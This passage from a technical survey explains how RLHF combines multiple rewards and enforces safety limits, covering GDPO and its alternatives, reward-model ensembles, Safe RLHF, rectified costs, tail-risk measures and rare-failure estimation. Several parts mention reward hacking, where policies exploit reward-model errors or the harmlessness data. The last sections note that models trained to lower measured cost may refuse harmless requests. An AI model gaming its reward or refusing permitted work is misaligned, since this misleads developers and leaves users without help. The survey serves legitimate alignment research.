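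The sum clearly favours the correct response. GDPO rescales both columns to the same spread, so they cancel and the model learns nothing from the group. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes the same objection to dividing a single graded reward by its spread, and reports faster improvement without the division.

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives that when each reward is normalised separately, the combined advantage responds to each one in proportion to the developer's weight divided by that reward's spread in the group. A criterion on which the responses barely differ therefore gets extra influence, even if those differences are mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error that GRPO's normalisation causes, and the bound quadruples when the spread halves.

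This can make GDPO push a model away from correct answers. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and only one, a correct one, lacks the required format. Its rewards total 1, the same as for a wrong answer in the right format. GDPO gives the badly formatted response an advantage of −1.65 and each wrong answer −0.62, because a rare format failure lies far from the group's mean format score.

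*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by lowering the weight of any reward that is already near its maximum. The simplest version multiplies the weight by one minus the reward's scaled average over the batch. If the whole batch had the same success rates as this group, the advantage before the final rescaling would become +0.17 for the correct response and −0.45 for the wrong ones. The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics.

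Two other methods keep the developer's relative weights within each group. Jiang and colleagues subtract the group's mean from the weighted total, as GRPO does, but divide by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, divide by a number that depends only on how the rewards correlate. Both report better results than GDPO:

| Task and model | Sum first (GRPO) | GDPO | New method |
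|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B (Jiang and colleagues) | 39.0% | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Jiang and colleagues) | 46.3% | 14.7% | 47.5% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (CorrGRPO) | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (CorrGRPO) | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

Rescaling over the batch is a more likely cause of GDPO's very low scores in mathematics than normalising each reward separately. When Jiang and colleagues kept the separate normalisation but left out the rescaling, the method scored 38.8% and 45.4%, about the same as summing the rewards first. However, Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the rescaling sometimes made training fail.

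These results also raise doubt about why GDPO sometimes helps. With equal weights, both new methods give identical signals to the three groups in the two-response example, as GRPO does. If they can still beat GDPO, the distinction between passing one test and passing two may matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) takes a simpler approach, estimating each reward's mean and spread once and keeping them fixed. This puts different kinds of reward on a common scale without magnifying small differences within a particular group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still implicitly weights rewards, so conflicting criteria interfere with one another. It proposes combining policies instead, which has the same consequences for criteria as it did for rater types.

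### Several reward models for one criterion

Developers sometimes train several reward models on the same criterion, because a policy tends to find responses that a single model overrates. Three common ways to combine such an ensemble are to take the mean score, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose five models agree except for one error of 10 points:

| Response | Scores | True value | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
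|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One model scores it too high | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One model scores it too low | 4, 4, 4, 4, −6 | 4 | 2 | −6 | −2 |

The mean spreads the error over five models, but still ranks the worst response first. The minimum ignores a single overestimate completely and passes on a single underestimate in full. Subtracting the standard deviation goes further, since it lowers a response's score even when the one disagreeing model likes it too much. In general, if one of n models makes an error e and the others agree, the mean minus k standard deviations changes by

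(e − k · |e| · √(n − 1)) / n

With five models, k = 0.5 cancels an overestimate exactly, and a larger k penalises it. An underestimate always lowers the score.

One reason to accept this asymmetry is that training makes the policy write more of whatever scores well, which steers it toward overestimated responses and away from underestimated ones. However, the policy may never learn a good response if one model scores it too low. The median would rank all three responses correctly here, but it would also ignore a real fault that only one model had detected.

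None of these rules helps with an error that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same raters. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues list averaging reward models as an existing defence against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

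Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, as it did for groups of raters. If one model's scores were all 100 points too low, its score would always be the minimum, but the mean would still rank responses in the same order.

### Comparisons made under different criteria

Sometimes developers combine the criteria even earlier, by training one reward model on comparisons that raters made using different criteria. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets receives no information about which criterion applied to each vote, so it averages over criteria as it does over raters.

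In the opening example, the lopsided response leads by 4 points on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness. If half of the votes concern each criterion, its share of the votes is the mean of σ(4) and σ(−3), or 51.5%. It wins, but the learned gap is only 0.06, while the mean of the two original gaps is 0.5. If more than about 52% of the comparisons concerned harmlessness, the balanced response would win. The mix of data therefore implicitly weights the criteria. According to Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, earlier developers who trained a single reward model on this dataset changed the share of helpfulness comparisons because the policy had learned to exploit the harmlessness part.

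If the dataset records the criterion, developers can fit separate reward models and choose how to combine them. If it doesn't, distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda theorem, can at least estimate how much a response's score varies. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

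Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each, so the distribution can have any shape.

Reward models in an ensemble trained on the same kind of data should agree more closely as the data grows, but disagreement between raters or criteria remains even with unlimited votes.

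Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. The first version of their model gave 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the two combined. The second gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected that something was missing from the combined data, although neither was given any information that there were two criteria.

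They then ranked responses by the 1% quantile, the value that a response's score falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. In the opening example, the lopsided response has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so its 1% quantile is about −6.6, while the balanced response stays at 1.

On the combined data, an ordinary reward model agreed with raters 68.2% of the time about which response was more helpful. Ranking by the low quantile lowered agreement to 66.4% with the first version and 66.2% with the second, but both versions were less likely than the ordinary model to prefer an unsafe response.

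The shape of the distribution can determine who benefits from this caution. Suppose both versions learned the true means and spreads in the running example, where A is worth 2 to most raters and 6 to the screen-reader users, while B is worth 3 and 0. The flexible version gives A a 1% quantile of 2 and B a 1% quantile of 0, so it ranks A first and protects the minority. The normal version gives A −0.9 and B −0.4, so it ranks B first. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the minority's strong liking for A widens the spread in both directions and lowers the 1% quantile of the response the minority needs.

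## Average safety limits and rare harmful responses

Instead of adding harmlessness to the reward, a developer can set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, does this with a cost model, which learns from raters' judgments of harm. It gives a positive cost to unsafe responses and a cost of zero or less to safe ones. Training then solves

maximise, over π: mean reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to mean cost ≤ 0

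The mean covers all prompts and responses, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe.

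If the developer replaces negative costs with zero before averaging, the costs become 0 and 5, their mean is 2.5, and the model fails. This rectified mean is zero only if every response is safe. Replacing negative values after averaging would change the mean from −2.5 to 0, and the model would still pass.

### What a mean cost below zero allows

Training algorithms usually enforce the mean limit by maximising reward − λ · cost. The multiplier λ rises while the mean cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. As λ falls, the pressure towards safety weakens, and training can let the mean cost rise back towards the limit in exchange for more helpfulness.

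*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) applied the mean limit to DPO and compared the result with a released Safe RLHF model. The comparison measured costs on five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The last column estimates the share of unsafe responses from the mean and standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution.

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost | Estimated unsafe share |
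|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

All three models meet the limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun consider the last one the best because it has the highest reward, but if its costs are roughly normally distributed, almost half of its responses are unsafe.

### Rectified policy optimization

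Peng and colleagues' algorithm, rectified policy optimization (RePO), penalises each unsafe response separately. Each training step has five parts:

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score it.
2. The algorithm separates safe responses, with costs of zero or less, from unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, it aims only at higher reward. For unsafe responses, it aims at (reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ), where the division keeps the two groups on a similar scale.
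4. It adds up these terms, divides by the batch size and updates the policy.
5. It raises λ in proportion to the batch's rectified mean cost, up to a fixed maximum.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ never decreases. The algorithm has to separate the responses by their actual costs because the policy update uses advantages, which only measure a response relative to the average. If the average is dangerous, a response can be less harmful than average and still be unsafe.

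Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a version of DPO that also limits the mean cost. They scored the results with the cost model used in training.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 56.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.3% |
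| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | – | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar mean costs, but Safe RLHF produced more than twice as many unsafe responses. When GPT-4o judged the Alpaca models, mostly on other prompts, it ranked the two methods in the same order but found many more unsafe responses, 49% for Safe RLHF and 28% for RePO. The cost model had clearly missed many unsafe responses.

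In another experiment, the starting model already had a mean cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made it no safer, whereas RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

### The mean of the worst 5%

Since 2024, several researchers have replaced the mean with a measure of the worst outcomes. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines for costs as the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose 99 responses cost −1 and one costs 50:

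| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (50 − 99) / 100 | −0.49 |
| Rectified mean | 50 / 100 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | (50 − 4) / 5 | 9.2 |

Only the plain mean meets a limit of zero. But low-cost responses can also offset a harmful one within the worst 5%. If the harmful response had a cost of 3 instead of 50, the mean of the worst 5% would be (3 − 4) / 5 = −0.2, which meets the limit, while the rectified mean would be 0.03, above the limit.

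A standard formula connects the two measures:

mean of the worst fraction α = minimum over thresholds η of [ η + (1/α) · mean of max(cost − η, 0) ]

At η = 0, the bracket equals the rectified mean divided by α. The tail mean therefore cannot exceed that value, and a policy with a rectified mean of zero meets a tail limit of zero at every α. Unlike the low-quantile scores in the previous section, the tail mean also depends on how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are.

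The developer must also decide whether to find the worst 5% of responses within each prompt or across all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the tail mean for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If a policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, the tail mean for that prompt is the cost of that response. In the example with costs of −10 and +5, this order gives −2.5 again, so the safe prompt still offsets the dangerous one. Pooling the responses across prompts before taking the tail would give 5.

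### Training on the tail

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J on whole batches of responses at first, so the models could learn from successes, then gradually dropped the better responses until only those with the lowest rewards remained. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, GPT-2's sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly from 44.3 to 47.4.

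That method needs a separate model for each value of α. Liu, Wu and colleagues instead trained one model that takes α as an input. A small network converts α into weights on five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1% to the model's size. The researchers tested it mainly on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table shows the average score of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses (higher is better).

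| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| On the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% was better by both measures. On film reviews, it improved the tail but seemed to lower the broader average. However, the review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.89 could be noise.

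*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. It sorts both sets of costs, compares them rank by rank and requires a large enough average reduction. One version counts only the highest-cost ranks, as CVaR does.

This method also cuts values off at zero before averaging, but it ignores ranks where costs have risen. Suppose costs fall by 12 at nine ranks in ten and rise by 50 at the worst tenth. The version that weights all ranks equally would record an average reduction of 10.8, above the 10 required in the experiments, and accept the policy. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if costs rise at no rank, and say that any increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

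The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B and judged the results with their cost model. The CVaR version gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. Its worst responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its mean cost was higher and its responses were less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's responses 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%. These figures varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so the test doesn't show a clear difference.

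Neither of the 2026 studies compared its method with RePO, so it remains unclear whether tail measures work better than rectified costs.

### Failures that never appear in the data

All of these objectives depend on the responses that the developer samples. Suppose a model fails with probability p, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

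(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even if a model gives 1,000 safe responses in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful responses per million. This bound assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test.

The same limit affects training. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, about 99% of batches of 128 contain no harmful response. The rectified mean of such a batch is zero, so RePO applies no penalty, just as GRPO gets no training signal from a group without failures. A tail objective still trains on the least safe responses in the batch, but this helps only if they resemble the harmful responses that the batch lacks.

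Changing how responses are sampled might solve this problem, though changing the objective can't. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to write low-reward responses that the main model might also produce. Their method, RePULSe, makes the main model less likely to write these responses, while ordinary reinforcement learning maintains its average reward.

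In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Ordinary training lowered this probability quickly at first, then only slightly. RePULSe kept lowering it, with nearly the same average reward. The method also improved the trade-off between average reward and bad responses on two larger models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters.

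RePULSe spends half of its samples on the second model, so the main model gets half as many updates from the same number of samples. It worked best when training was close to finished and further ordinary updates would have gained little. If the original model rarely fails, the second model may have too few bad responses to learn from. RePULSe searches for bad responses to given prompts, not for the prompts that cause them, and relies on a reward model to recognise a bad response.

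### Estimating the rate of rare failures

A developer can sometimes estimate a failure rate far below 3/n by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a particular harmful output. When that output is a specific text, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, even if the model never writes the text during the test.

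They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Their method assumes that −log p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.1%. −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 prompts reduces it by a quarter twice more, to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2% of the time.

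In tests about instructions for making dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method fits its trend to only the ten riskiest prompts, so an unusual sample can skew the forecast. It also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as test prompts, an assumption attackers can easily violate.

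In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimate how often a random input makes a small transformer choose a particular next token. Earlier estimators that search for such inputs often find none and return zero. Another earlier estimator, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. This turns n samples into n² but tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

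Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was more accurate than the recombination method on two of three models and nearly tied with it on the third. The recombination method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit. The target tokens were not harmful, and recognising a harmful answer in ordinary text is harder than recognising a target token.

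### The case for limiting the mean

The mean limit remains in use partly because it is easy to optimise. Liu, Zheng and Sun show that some value of λ turns the constrained problem into ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λc, where c is the cost. The exact solution from the opening section therefore still applies, and the developer only needs to find λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same property to steer a model without retraining it. The method finds λ by solving a convex problem in one variable, where every local optimum is also a global one.

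When the limit applies to every response, no fixed λ is guaranteed to give the right solution, because a language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small, and so its rectified mean cost never reaches exactly zero. This is why RePO keeps raising λ and needs a maximum value for it.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, deliberately cut off negative values after averaging. Their objective is

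mean reward − λ · max(mean cost − limit, 0)

With a large enough fixed λ, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen amount. They reject limits on individual responses because these would make training depend on the worst violation, which they call "brittle". RePO partly avoids this dependence by averaging the violations, but Pandit and colleagues' objective would still accept the model with costs of −10 and +5.

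*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that stronger safety training can make models overly cautious or evasive. Rectified costs don't necessarily make this worse. When λ is positive, the mean limit rewards a model for lowering a cost from −1 to −10, perhaps by refusing a harmless request. The rectified cost is zero at both values, so it doesn't reward that change. RePO scored higher on helpfulness than Safe RLHF on both models, although an average helpfulness score doesn't show how often a model refuses.

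Errors in the cost model are a stronger reason for caution. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model labelled a refusal to help someone get into government databases as unsafe, apparently because it contained words like "dangerous". They explain that training on comparisons can cause such errors, because when raters compare two safe responses, the model must give the slightly less safe one a higher cost, which can push that cost above zero. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

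Such errors tend to cancel in a mean, but not if the developer sets negative costs to zero before averaging. Suppose every response has a true cost of −1, and the cost model adds normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The measured mean is still −1, but 31% of responses appear unsafe, the rectified mean is 0.40, and the mean of the worst 5% is 3.1. To reduce these false alarms to 1% of responses, training would have to lower the average true cost to about −4.7, and refusing more requests may be the easiest way to do that.
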